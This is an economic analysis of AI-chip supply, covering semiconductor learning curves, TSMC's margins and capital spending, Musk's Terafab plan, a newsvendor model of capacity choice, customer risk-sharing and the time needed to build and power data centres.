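The standard way to describe this kind of progress is a learning curve. If E is experience, usually measured by all the units produced so far, the cost of a unit is

c(E) = c₁ × E^(−b)

where c₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of experience cuts the cost by the same share, 1 − 2^(−b), called the learning rate. If b is 0.32, the learning rate is 20 percent. Doublings come quickly at first and then take longer and longer, since each one requires as much output as all the previous ones together.

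The classic measurement of how chipmakers' costs fall with experience is Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994). They used quarterly shipments and prices from 1974 to 1992 for 32 makers of DRAM, covering seven generations of chip. Firms don't publish their production costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices, using a model in which a firm with a larger market share charges a higher markup. Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output. A firm learned about three times as much from making a unit itself as from a rival making one, and it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones. Very little of the learning carried over from one generation of memory to the next.

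Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, a revision of a 2024 paper, studied the kind of factory that makes AI processors: foundries, which manufacture other companies' designs. Their data are 17,089 survey responses from chip designers about the wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019, roughly a fifth of the market. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on whose experience counts:

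| Experience included | Learning rate |
|---|---|
| The foundry's own output on the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its output on other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also other countries' output on the same technology | 22.3% |

In the full model, a foundry learns about seven times as much from each wafer it makes as from a foreign one. Unlike the memory makers in the older study, it also learns from its other technologies, which helps explain how TSMC could keep a lead from one node to the next.

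The jump from 12 to 22 percent arises mainly because foundries that adopted a technology late, such as China's at 90 nanometres, started out charging less than the pioneers had. Goldberg and colleagues attribute these lower starting prices largely to knowledge that had already spread, though they cannot rule out subsidies aimed at the first years of production. The memory estimates are also uncertain, because *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds less learning in DRAM once it accounts for firms selling several products at once.

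Both sets of estimates can be used to calculate a newcomer's handicap. Suppose a leader has made 10 million units and a newcomer 1 million.

- If firms learned nothing from each other, the newcomer's costs would be about 2.1 times the leader's, at a learning rate of 20 percent.
- With Irwin and Klenow's spillovers, each rival unit counts for about 0.3 of an own unit. The newcomer then has the experience of 4 million units and the leader 10.3 million, and the newcomer's costs are 36 percent higher.
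- With Goldberg and colleagues' figures, a foreign unit counts for 0.14 and the gap is nearly 70 percent.

Spillovers help the newcomer a lot, but a gap of 36 to 70 percent is still hard to survive in an ordinary market. In a shortage, the gap may not matter much, because customers will pay a high price for any chip that works.

Neither study is much help in estimating costs in 2026. Irwin and Klenow's method works only if firms have spare capacity, so that prices follow costs. In 2025, some DRAM prices rose sevenfold even though memory makers had more experience than ever. The foundry data end in 2019, before N3 existed.

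### Why speed costs extra

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that yields improved because companies assigned engineers to run experiments and solve problems. Producing more wafers was not enough, although a learning curve can make improvement look like an automatic result of output. A new process also slowed progress on older processes in the same factory, because debugging it drew away scarce engineers.

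That finding suggests why costs rise with speed. A chipmaker might have 10,000 experienced engineers and need 8,000 of them to keep its existing factories running well. If a new factory needs 500, the company can open four at once. For a fifth, it has to take 500 from the existing factories. If those factories sell $100 billion of chips a year and losing the engineers cuts their output of working chips by 1 percent, the fifth factory costs an extra $1 billion a year in lost sales before it has sold anything. The company could train more people, but its experienced engineers would have to take time from their work to teach them.

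Economists represent this with a convex adjustment cost. If a company adds capacity for x thousand wafers a month within one year, the cost is

C(x) = px + (h/2)x²

Adding capacity for another thousand wafers costs p + hx, where p is the ordinary price of the building and machines, x is the capacity added per year, and h measures how steeply the cost rises with x. Spreading a total expansion of X evenly over T years costs pX + (h/2)X²/T, so halving the time doubles the extra cost, (h/2)X²/T.

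Suppose p is $500 million and h is $10 million, which are invented but plausible values. Adding capacity for 60,000 wafers a month over three years would then cost $36 billion, with $30 billion for the factories and $6 billion for the extra cost of building quickly. Adding the same capacity in one year would cost $48 billion.

Suppose a wafer sells for $20,000 and costs $5,000 to run through a finished factory. Capacity for a thousand wafers a month then earns $180 million a year after running costs, or $900 million over five years, ignoring interest. The company should expand until capacity for the next thousand also costs $900 million, which happens when it adds 40,000 wafers a month of capacity each year. If customers paid $25,000 per wafer, it would add 70,000. In this model, spending more raises the chip limit C, but each addition costs more than the last. The best rate of expansion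 depends heavily on how long the company expects demand to last. If it counts on only three years of sales at $20,000, it should add just 4,000 wafers a month, and suppliers' fear of overbuilding becomes a bigger obstacle than any lack of engineers.

### Copying a factory

Chipmakers have found ways to move knowledge they can't write down. Intel's method, Copy Exactly, is to get a process working in a development factory and then have the production factories duplicate everything that might matter, including the machines, settings, suppliers and even the piping. A site may not change anything until engineers have shown the change is harmless. The policy makes sense because nobody knows which details matter. Hatch and Mowery's results support it, since factories introduced new processes more successfully when their equipment matched the development site's and when they were close to it.

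Copying a process only helps, though, if the development team has got it to work well. Intel had planned volume production on its 10-nanometre process for around 2016 and managed it only in 2019, despite having used Copy Exactly for decades.

TSMC's first factory in Arizona tested whether the company could transfer its process knowledge overseas. In July 2023, TSMC delayed the promised start of production from 2024 to 2025, saying it could not find enough skilled workers to install the equipment. It sent technicians from Taiwan to help, and it had already sent American recruits to Taiwan for training. The factory began volume production in late 2024, and TSMC reported yields comparable to those in Taiwan.

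So the difficulty in Arizona came before the factory ran, and was more with the workers who install pipes and machines than with the engineers who tune the process. Installation also takes skill learned by practice, but many more people work in that trade. The good yields show that TSMC can transfer its knowledge to a country where few people have it, if it sends enough staff. They are weaker evidence that it could do so at ten sites at once.

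The cost appears in TSMC's accounts. In October it told investors that its overseas factories would lower the whole company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in later years as more American factories start up, according to 张's transcript. (Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, including wear on factories.) TSMC doesn't publish separate margins for those factories, but they can be roughly estimated from the factories' share of revenue. If that share is 10 percent, their margin must be about 20 points lower than at home, or 48 percent against 68 percent. Each dollar of sales would then cost about 60 percent more to produce abroad. If the share is 15 percent, it would cost about 40 percent more.

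Learning accounts for only part of that. American wages and construction costs are also higher, a half-empty factory spreads its costs over fewer wafers, and the factory in Japan makes older, less profitable chips.

Starting a new process lowers TSMC's margin more than starting production in a new country. TSMC expected N2's rapid growth to lower its margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, according to a text of its July call on AllMind, a financial site. If N2 provides 12 percent of revenue in that half-year, N2's margin is around 40 percent, compared with about 70 percent for the rest of the company. An N2 wafer would then cost about twice as much per dollar of sales as TSMC's other wafers. This is partly because TSMC has yet to pay off the new machines, but early yields and small volumes surely contribute.

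### Rivals with the same machines

One objection to the whole argument is that process knowledge spreads between firms. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that it spreads through ASML and other suppliers, which work with every leading chipmaker, and through designers that order from several foundries. If TSMC and ASML improve a step together, ASML's other customers may benefit later. Pillai, in *A Model of Technological Progress in the Microprocessor Industry*, goes further and attributes progress in microprocessors to successive generations of better equipment. On this view, much of the know-how is built into equipment that anyone can buy.

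Intel's troubles partly fit this view, because its 10-nanometre process did not use EUV lithography, which would have simplified the hardest steps. Samsung's experience fits it less well. Samsung adopted EUV early and began making 3-nanometre chips in June 2022, about six months before TSMC, but its yields were reportedly low and most large customers stayed with TSMC. Intel has since bought many EUV machines too, but in October 2025 its finance chief said that yields on its new 18A process were high enough to supply products but still too low for normal profits, and that they might not reach the industry's usual level until 2027.

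Process knowledge also moves between companies when engineers change jobs. The best-known case is Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher who left in 2009 and joined Samsung in 2011. By early 2015, Samsung was mass-producing chips with a new kind of transistor, slightly ahead of TSMC. Taiwanese courts found for TSMC in a trade-secrets case and barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. Hiring him may have helped Samsung catch up, but catching up still took about four years, and Samsung did not keep the lead.

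TSMC told investors in July that rivals such as Samsung and Intel had money and government support, but that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust would decide the contest, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC has an interest in saying this, but the record supports it reasonably well. Both rivals have the capital, the clean rooms and the machines, yet TSMC still makes the great majority of the most advanced chips.

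A chip designed for TSMC's process must be redesigned before Samsung can make it, which can take a year or more, so even a rival with perfect yields would win customers slowly. Rivals can still win large orders, as Samsung did in 2025 with a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla, and more customers will pay for a redesign the longer TSMC turns orders away.

### Terafab

Elon Musk's plan to make his own chips has drawn attention to who holds the knowledge needed to make them. His project, Terafab, is to supply Tesla and SpaceX with chips for cars, robots and data centres in space. Intel joined in April 2026. Shilov (2026) reports in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* that on 7 October Musk rejected rumours that TSMC would take over the project and suggested that TSMC could sublease clean-room space, while Intel reaffirmed its agreement to provide its 14A process.

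Musk treats chip manufacturing as an engineering problem that outsiders can solve. 박 (2026) reports in *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* that Musk had visited chip factories and noticed that they did not use custom machines. He wants Terafab to start with standard equipment, modify it to process more wafers, and build its own machines wherever there is a bottleneck. This is almost the opposite of Copy Exactly. It might well work for moving wafers or for some of the simpler steps, but chipmaking has a thousand steps that affect one another, so a faster machine can easily lower the yield at a much later step.

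In October, Wei made it a condition that TSMC run the plant, but he left its ownership open. People in the industry told 박 that chipmakers feared losing their know-how to a customer who could become a competitor. Wei did not give this reason, and a company might insist on control simply to protect its reputation for quality. Still, TSMC was prepared to negotiate over the building and its ownership, which money can buy, but not over who runs the process.

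By early November, Musk was reportedly more open to involving TSMC. Seyfferth (2026), in *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*, cites a report in the trade paper Digitimes that TSMC might build and run the plant after all. If so, one of the world's richest buyers will have concluded that hiring TSMC is quicker than developing the process knowledge himself.

### Cost or scarcity rent?

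TSMC's profit margins give no evidence that process knowledge makes chips expensive to produce. TSMC (2026) reported a gross margin of 59.9 percent for 2025, up from 56.1 percent in 2024. The margin was 66.2 percent in the first quarter of 2026, 67.7 percent in the second and 66.4 percent in the third. At the third-quarter margin, TSMC's average price is about three times its cost of production.

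Of the other 66 cents, 8 cents go to research and other operating expenses. Investors also need a return on the factories, which takes another 16 cents if TSMC has $200 billion invested in them and needs to earn 15 percent a year. That leaves about 42 cents of scarcity rent, which TSMC can charge because nobody else can supply enough comparable chips.

Most of this rent predates the present shortage. TSMC already had a 56 percent margin in 2024, and its N3 factories still had spare capacity in early 2025. The company attributes the increase since then mainly to fuller factories and lower costs. So the rent seems to come largely from TSMC's lead over its rivals, and the shortage has added to it. Supply-chain sources quoted in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) thought TSMC had become more explicit about the bargaining power this lead gives it.

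However, expansion can be expensive even when margins are high, because margins reflect existing factories, some of which TSMC has finished paying for. In the adjustment-cost example, running a finished factory costs $5,000 per wafer. If the company adds 40,000 wafers a month of capacity in a year, the last of those wafers also cost $15,000 each in capital, which brings their full cost to the $20,000 price. The company would still report high profits overall, but it would lose money on any capacity it added beyond that in the same year.

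The better test is what TSMC's newest capacity earns, which is around 40 percent for N2 and 48 to 55 percent for the overseas factories, by the rough figures above. New capacity is clearly more expensive than old capacity, but it is still very profitable at the pace TSMC has chosen, and TSMC seems to have room to expand faster before costs rise to match prices.

Adding chip capacity in a hurry would raise costs only slightly for the companies that buy the chips. On the earlier estimate, a gigawatt needs about 23,400 N3 wafers. At $20,000 each, they cost $470 million, about 1 percent of the gigawatt's total cost of $45 billion. If a crash programme tripled the cost of a wafer, the gigawatt would become only about 2 percent more expensive. In the worked example of a chip shortage, one more gigawatt was worth $20 billion in profit, so each missing wafer cost the builders about $850,000. That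 example is invented, and extra N3 wafers are useless without matching memory and packaging, but the gap between $20,000 and $850,000 is so wide that even very expensive additional capacity would be worth paying for.

The cost of scarce engineers therefore can't be the main limit on chip supply. Time is a more likely limit, and here there is a strong case that clean rooms and machines are the real constraint. Better-trained staff could shorten the one to two years that a new factory takes to reach full output, but not the two to three years it takes to build. TSMC's conversion of N5 machines and reuse of space in old factories also suggest that clean rooms and machines are the constraint, since a company with empty clean rooms and too few engineers would have no reason to do either.

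Intel, Samsung and Musk, by contrast, can finance buildings and order machines, but they lack a process that yields as well as TSMC's. If they had one, customers whom TSMC turns away could buy from them, and the world's supply of advanced chips would depend less on how many factories TSMC decided to build two or three years earlier.

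## Why chipmakers invest less than their customers ask for

TSMC could pay for more factories than it is building. At the end of September 2026 it held about $126 billion in cash and securities, twice its capex budget for the year, according to 张's transcript of its October call. But its managers have to choose the pace of expansion two or three years before the new factories produce chips. If AI demand fades in the meantime, TSMC bears much of the loss. Memory makers face the same risk, and past slumps have hurt them much more.

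### Investment fell as AI took off

CNAS finds that TSMC and the main memory makers had lower capex in the two years after ChatGPT's release than in 2022. TSMC's capex did not pass its 2022 level until 2025.

| TSMC | Capex, billions of dollars | Revenue, billions of dollars | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36.3 | 75.9 | 48% |
| 2023 | 30.4 | 69.3 | 44% |
| 2024 | 29.8 | 90.1 | 33% |
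| 2025 | 40.9 | 122.4 | 33% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 60 to 64 | about 176 | 34 to 36% |

TSMC spent nearly half of its revenue on capex in 2022 and should spend only about a third in 2026, in the middle of a severe shortage. Its revenue in 2026 should be 2.3 times its 2022 level, but its capex only about 1.7 times. Higher prices explain part of the difference, since the same machines bring in more revenue when wafers sell for more.

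TSMC began 2026 with a capital budget of $52 billion to $56 billion and later raised it to $60 billion to $64 billion. In October it raised its sales growth forecast from slightly above 40 percent to about 44 percent but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). Leaving the budget unchanged is weak evidence of caution, because TSMC was already struggling to spend what it had planned. It had spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, according to 张's *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期，同比激增68.7%，毛利率小幅承压*. To reach even $60 billion, it would have to spend 40 percent more in the fourth quarter than in the third.

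Analysts expect TSMC's capital spending to rise further in 2027. In October their average forecast was $75 billion, while Goldman Sachs forecast $85 billion and UBS $90 billion. By mid-November the average had risen to about $80 billion, and Bank of America thought $80 billion to $90 billion was possible, according to 钛媒体's *美银：预计台积电2027年资本开支或达900亿美元，先进制程扩产加速*. The company's board had just approved another $41 billion of spending, which took the year's approvals to more than double those of 2025.

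On 4 December TSMC pledged $100 billion for its American operations, on top of an earlier $265 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*). The 12 factories planned for the Arizona site will take many years to build, so the pledge is weak evidence about spending in 2027.

These forecasts imply that TSMC's capex will grow by 21 to 45 percent in 2027. Nvidia's managers expect the capex of the top five cloud companies to grow by more than 60 percent. The two rates don't have to match, because chips improve and cloud companies also buy land and buildings, but TSMC is clearly planning for slower growth than the cloud companies are.

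### Slumps and double orders

Memory makers have the most reason to be careful. One company's DRAM is much like another's, so a small surplus lowers the price for everyone. When memory is scarce, prices rise sharply and every producer has a reason to build factories. The new factories open at about the same time, prices collapse, and producers stop investing until the next shortage. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. The German company Qimonda failed in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012.

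The latest slump came just as the AI boom began, and companies that would soon be among the main suppliers of AI hardware were trying to save cash. SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion) in 2023. Micron cut its capex from $12 billion in its 2022 financial year to less than $8 billion in 2023.

The current expansion could end the same way. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung all plan to open large factories in 2027 or 2028, and each would be better off if the other two waited.

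Chipmakers also have a recent reason to distrust their customers' orders. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, carmakers cancelled chip orders because they expected a recession. Chip factories gave the capacity to other customers and had none left when car sales recovered. CNAS cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion in 2021. Chip buyers responded by ordering more than they needed, often from several suppliers at once.

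When chips are rationed, customers can quickly inflate their orders far beyond what they need. For example, a chipmaker can produce 100 units, but its customers need 125, so it fills 80 percent of every order. Customers who notice this order 156 units next time, because 80 percent of 156 is 125. The chipmaker can still produce only 100, so it now fills 64 percent, and the customers raise their orders to 195. They still need only 125 units, but demand appears to be almost twice the supply. If the chipmaker expanded its capacity to 195 units, 70 units of that capacity would be idle once customers stopped padding their orders.

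The excess capacity of 2022 came about in much the same way, and it brought manufacturers heavy losses.

### How much capacity is worth building

Economists' standard model for choosing capacity before demand is known is called the newsvendor model, after a newspaper seller who has to decide in the morning how many copies to buy. Let K be the capacity and D the uncertain demand. Cu is the profit lost on each unit the company could have sold but can't make, and Co is the loss on each unit of idle capacity.

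One more unit of capacity earns Cu if demand turns out to be higher than K, and loses Co if it doesn't. The company should keep building until the two sides balance:

Co × P(D ≤ K) = Cu × P(D > K)

which gives

P(D ≤ K) = Cu/(Cu + Co)

In words, it should build until the chance that it can meet all demand equals Cu/(Cu + Co).

If each wafer of missing capacity loses the company twice as much money as each wafer of unused capacity (Cu = 2, Co = 1), it should build enough to have a two-thirds chance of meeting demand. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 60,000 and 180,000 wafers a month. The company should then build capacity for 140,000, 20,000 more than the average demand. It will still run short one time in three, so a shortage by itself doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake.

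Under the model, TSMC's margins seem to justify building even more. At a gross margin of 66 percent, a $20,000 wafer costs $6,800 to make and brings in $13,200 of gross profit. An idle factory saves materials and power, but its machines still lose value. If that depreciation is half of the cost of a wafer, then Co, the loss on each wafer of unused capacity, is $3,400. TSMC should then build enough capacity to meet demand about 80 percent of the time, which is 156,000 wafers in the example.

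But the 66 percent is an average that includes old factories, and the decision is about new ones. By the rough estimates above, TSMC's newest capacity has a margin of around 40 to 55 percent. At 45 percent, a $20,000 wafer costs $11,000 and earns $9,000, and perhaps three-quarters of the cost is for buildings and machines. Cu is then $9,000 and Co is $8,250, so the target falls to 52 percent, or about 123,000 wafers. That is barely above average demand, so TSMC can be very profitable and still have only a modest incentive to build spare capacity.

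### Why TSMC and the memory makers hold back

Fear of a long slump explains some of the remaining caution. In January 2026 an analyst asked TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, whether AI demand was real. Wei said he was "very nervous about it" and that careless investment would be "a big disaster to TSMC for sure". TSMC also still reserves cheaper capacity for Apple, which it would have little reason to do if it were sure that AI companies would keep buying.

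A company that fears a slump may prefer to wait even when building now looks profitable. Stan (2026), in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, reports that each factory on a possible Texas site would cost at least $20 billion. Suppose a $20 billion factory would earn $30 billion if the boom lasted and $5 billion if it ended, and that the boom has a two-in-three chance of lasting. Building now has an expected profit of about $1.7 billion. If TSMC waits a year to learn whether the boom will last, it can build only if it will. Even if the delay reduces the factory's profit by $4 billion, to $6 billion, the expected profit from waiting is $4 billion.

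Waiting is worthwhile unless the delay would cost TSMC more than $7.5 billion, perhaps because a rival would win the customers permanently. TSMC can wait because its lead over Samsung and Intel makes such a loss unlikely.

Physical limits on how fast TSMC can expand have become more important during 2026. According to 张, TSMC is building or equipping about 20 factories at once, compared with its usual four or five. In June, Wei told reporters "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). He also described shortages of equipment and shortages among upstream suppliers (Chen, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*). The board's approvals have grown faster than actual spending, which is consistent with TSMC wanting to build faster than its suppliers can deliver. But physical limits can't explain the low budgets of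 2023 and 2024, because TSMC had spent more in 2022.

The more cynical explanation is that shortages are profitable. A dominant supplier knows that new capacity will lower the price of everything it sells. If 10 percent more wafers reduced TSMC's price by 5 percent, its revenue would grow only 4.5 percent. At the example's original price of $20,000 per wafer, each extra wafer would add $9,000 in revenue, less than the $11,000 it costs to make.

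TSMC's rising margins are consistent with limiting output to drive up prices, but its pricing mostly isn't. In the earlier example of a chip shortage, each missing wafer cost the builders about $850,000 in profit, so a company exploiting scarcity could charge them far more than $20,000 per wafer. TSMC may be keeping prices moderate to give customers less reason to help its rivals, but in that case it isn't limiting output to raise them.

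The suspicion that chipmakers are restricting supply to raise prices is more plausible for memory, where prices have risen several-fold and three companies control most of the supply. Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing DRAM prices. There is no comparable evidence about the present shortage, and the memory makers' losses in 2023 are enough to explain why they invested so little.

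Caution seems to best explain TSMC's budgets up to 2025, while the speed of construction matters more for late 2026. The change is gradual. In July TSMC still foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, so it could probably have planned for somewhat more.

### Is TSMC holding AI back?

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, calls TSMC the brake on the AI buildout in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*, published in January 2026. He argues that today's chip shortage results from TSMC's flat capex after 2022. He also argues that a bigger shortage may come around 2028, because TSMC's spending was still growing more slowly than the hyperscalers'.

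Thompson accepts that TSMC is acting rationally. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are for factories and machines, so its costs barely fall when orders do. But he points out that when TSMC limits its own risk by building less, the hyperscalers risk losing revenue they could have earned, possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. That loss would be less noticeable than a bankruptcy. He thinks asking TSMC to build more won't help, because TSMC has already refused the risk of overbuilding. In his view, only the fear of losing business to Samsung or Intel would change its mind, so the hyperscalers should help make those companies competitive, even if it is expensive.

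The newsvendor model supports the core of this argument. For each wafer it fails to supply, TSMC counts only its own lost profit, roughly $9,000 if the wafer would have come from a new factory, while its customers might lose $850,000. A company that owned the whole chain from wafer to data centre would aim to meet demand about 99 percent of the time. The $850,000 is illustrative and assumes that memory, packaging and power are available, but the target would stay above 90 percent even if the true loss were a tenth as large.

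Thompson's account of 2023 and 2024 is open to challenge. TSMC's revenue fell in 2023, and its N3 factories still had spare capacity in early 2025. AI companies were mostly waiting for packaging or power in 2023 and 2024, according to CNAS, so more N3 wafers would have helped them little. A factory approved in 2023 would have opened at about the right time, since N3 was full by late 2025. But TSMC's managers would have had to approve it while existing machines were idle and soon after earlier customers had cancelled double orders.

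TSMC has also changed course since Thompson wrote. By April it had added N3 factories, and Thompson thought its tone on AI had gone from sceptical to convinced, according to Ray Data Co's notes in *TSMC Earnings, New N3 Fabs, The Nvidia Ramp* (2026). That somewhat weakens his prediction for 2028. But Wei told investors in October that customers kept raising their requests and that he couldn't tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, according to 郑's *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (2026).

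Thompson also overlooks a quicker remedy than building up a rival. If the hyperscalers stand to lose so much more than TSMC, they can pay it to take the risk. In the example where Cu = 2 and Co = 1, if customers promise to cover half the loss on idle capacity, Co falls to 0.5 and TSMC's target rises from 67 to 80 percent, so it builds for 156,000 wafers instead of 140,000. If they cover the entire loss, TSMC should build for the highest demand anyone expects.

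### How customers take on the risk

Customers can commit to future chip purchases in several ways, some of which protect the chipmaker better than others. A prepayment is the safest, because the chipmaker receives cash before it builds and deducts the amount from later bills. Under a multi-year purchase agreement, the customer promises to buy a certain volume or pay a penalty if it doesn't, which protects the chipmaker only to the extent that the customer can pay. A reservation without a penalty offers little protection. CNAS reports that customers have already booked TSMC's N2 capacity through 2028, and all of a planned fourth factory in Arizona before construction began. Nobody outside the companies knows how firmly these bookings commit the customers.

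Nvidia has taken on more of this risk than anyone else. Its supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity from companies such as TSMC and the memory makers, rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter of 2026. That increase was almost as large as Nvidia's revenue for the quarter. At its recent cost of sales, about $29 billion a quarter, $390 billion would pay for more than three years of products, or less than two years' worth if those costs keep growing by 20 percent a quarter. Nvidia is therefore betting on continued growth, and its commitments let suppliers build with more confidence.

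If one buyer loses its funding, Nvidia can sell the chips to someone else in the queue. It made a similar switch in March 2026, when uncertainty over export rules held up sales of its H200 chip to China. According to CNAS, Nvidia moved the H200's TSMC capacity to Vera Rubin, for which it had firm orders from American companies.

It would be much harder to replace many buyers at once. Customers other than hyperscalers provide about 44 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and the same share of its supply commitments is about $170 billion. If half of these customers' purchases fell through and the hyperscalers didn't want the chips, Nvidia would have about $86 billion of parts on order without a buyer. That is less than four months of revenue at the current rate, so Nvidia could survive it, though its revenue would be falling at the same time. It would probably cut its prices, write off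 some of the stock and ask suppliers to postpone deliveries.

The slump of 2022 was a small example of what can happen when demand falls after a customer has committed to buying chips. Nvidia had paid TSMC in advance for capacity during the shortage, and then demand for its gaming chips collapsed. It reportedly asked TSMC to reduce its orders, and TSMC agreed only to delay some of them. Nvidia wrote off more than a billion dollars in one quarter, mostly for excess stock.

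TSMC would not be fully protected either. It could insist that Nvidia, one of its largest customers, take every wafer, but Nvidia would then have a large stock of chips and little need to order more. Nvidia's commitments also cover at most a few years of production, while a factory needs orders for much longer to pay off. A loss of funding among AI companies in 2027 would therefore affect chip supply mainly through the factories that TSMC decided not to build for 2029 and 2030.

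### Checking the customers' customers

Because contracts cover only part of the risk, TSMC also tries to verify for itself that demand is real. Before TSMC set its 2026 budget, Wei spent three to four months talking to customers and to the cloud companies that buy from them. The cloud companies told him they had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. TSMC then looked into the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and Wei described the situation as "so far, so good".

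By October investors were more worried about money. An analyst on that month's call asked how TSMC accounted for power shortages, recent funding problems and missing parts, and how it would avoid overbuilding. According to 박, TSMC answered that it considers the cloud companies' capex, construction progress, finances and power supply, and that it still estimated demand would exceed supply. It had also sent teams to the United States to inspect data centres and their power connections. Wei said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared.

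These checks on buildings are more useful than an order book, which can include duplicate orders. But the cloud companies want TSMC to expand, so they have good reason to sound well prepared. *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (Авдеев, 2026) cites a less reassuring report from June that builders had started work on only half of the American data centres due to open in 2026.

The inspections also cover the wrong years. A data centre under construction in late 2026 will mostly use chips from factories that already exist or are about to open. A factory that TSMC approves now will supply data centres in 2029 and later, which can't be inspected yet. Before approving it, TSMC has to judge whether AI companies will earn enough by then to pay for the chips, and whether investors will keep lending to them until they do.

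## Data centres and power: how fast chips can be put to work

A typical data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build once the developer has its permits, according to Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026). A new connection to the electricity grid often takes much longer, so the limit on powered sites (S in the earlier model) depends largely on whether builders can find power elsewhere.

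### From land to running chips

A developer looks for land near a high-voltage line or a gas pipeline and applies for building, water and air-pollution permits. It also asks the local utility for a connection. The utility studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load, and often has to build new ones. Meanwhile the developer orders transformers, which lower the voltage of the incoming power, along with chillers and backup generators. Once the building has a roof, crews fit the cooling and wiring, bring in the racks and test them.

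| Step | Usual time | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 6 to 18 months | first |
| Grid connection | 2 to 5 years, longer in crowded areas | alongside everything else |
| Large transformers | 2 to 3 years | alongside permits and building |
| Chillers, switchgear, generators | 1 to 2 years | alongside permits and building |
| Building | 18 to 24 months | after permits |
| Fitting out and installing racks | about 5 months | at the end of building |

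The building time comes from Goldman, and the last row uses the 150 days that Epoch AI allows between a finished roof and first operation. The other times are rough industry figures for the United States.

Because many steps overlap, the opening date depends on the slowest sequence of steps. Suppose that permits take 12 months and construction then takes 20, while the grid connection takes 48 months from the start. The building is ready after 32 months but has no power for another 16, so faster construction would not open it sooner. If the developer can get gas turbines within 30 months instead, the chips start running in month 32.

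Building new power plants and transmission lines takes longer still. GIXtools' *Data center growth puts unprecedented pressure on power grids* cites McKinsey's estimates of three to five years for gas and renewable plants and seven to ten for transmission lines. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a data vendor's review of 42 companies' disclosures, gives a median of 61 months from grid request to operation, but this figure is less reliable. The review gives no source for it, and it resembles Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's published figures for power plants, so it may not describe data centres.

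Some builders have been much faster. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). But xAI skipped the slowest steps by moving into an empty factory and bringing its own turbines.

### Capacity added and capacity due

In late November 2026 the 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's database had 15.7 GW of IT power, or 20.4 GW including cooling and other overhead. They hold about 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, though Epoch AI thinks the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1,246 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put it at 946 MW earlier that month and projected that five sites would pass 1,500 MW by the end of 2028.

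Goldman provides better figures for yearly additions, but they cover all American data centres, including those that do no AI work.

| Year | US capacity added, GW |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 6.4 |
| 2025 | 8.5 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 13.6 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 36.3 |

Goldman calls the last two figures "scheduled" and expects only 50 to 60 percent of scheduled capacity to open on time. Its forecast seems to allow for delays already, though, so the 36.3 GW probably should not be cut in half. Builders added 2.2 GW in the first quarter of 2026, and Goldman's risk-adjusted estimate for the other three quarters is 11.5 GW, which together make 13.7 GW.

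Even so, the 2027 figure looks too high. The research firm IIR Energy forecast a similar 37 GW, but by 4 August builders had not begun clearing land for about 20 GW of it, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026), a summary of an article in Inc. magazine. The median project takes about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so a typical site started that day would open in February 2028. SynMax, which monitors construction by satellite, therefore expected 2027 completions to reach only the low 20s of gigawatts. SynMax sells this monitoring, but its argument is hard to dispute. Its forecast is still more than twice what builders added in 2025.

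Chip sales give an estimate of how much power new chips need. Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, as mentioned earlier. The computing power of chips sold grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, while energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The power needed by each year's chips should therefore grow about 1.8-fold a year (2.5/1.4). If past growth was the same, the chips sold in 2025 account for about 13 of the 30 GW.

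| GW, including cooling and overhead | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips worldwide | 24 | 43 |
| New AI chips in the US, if it gets two-thirds | 16 | 29 |
| New US data centre capacity | 13.6 | 22 to 36 |

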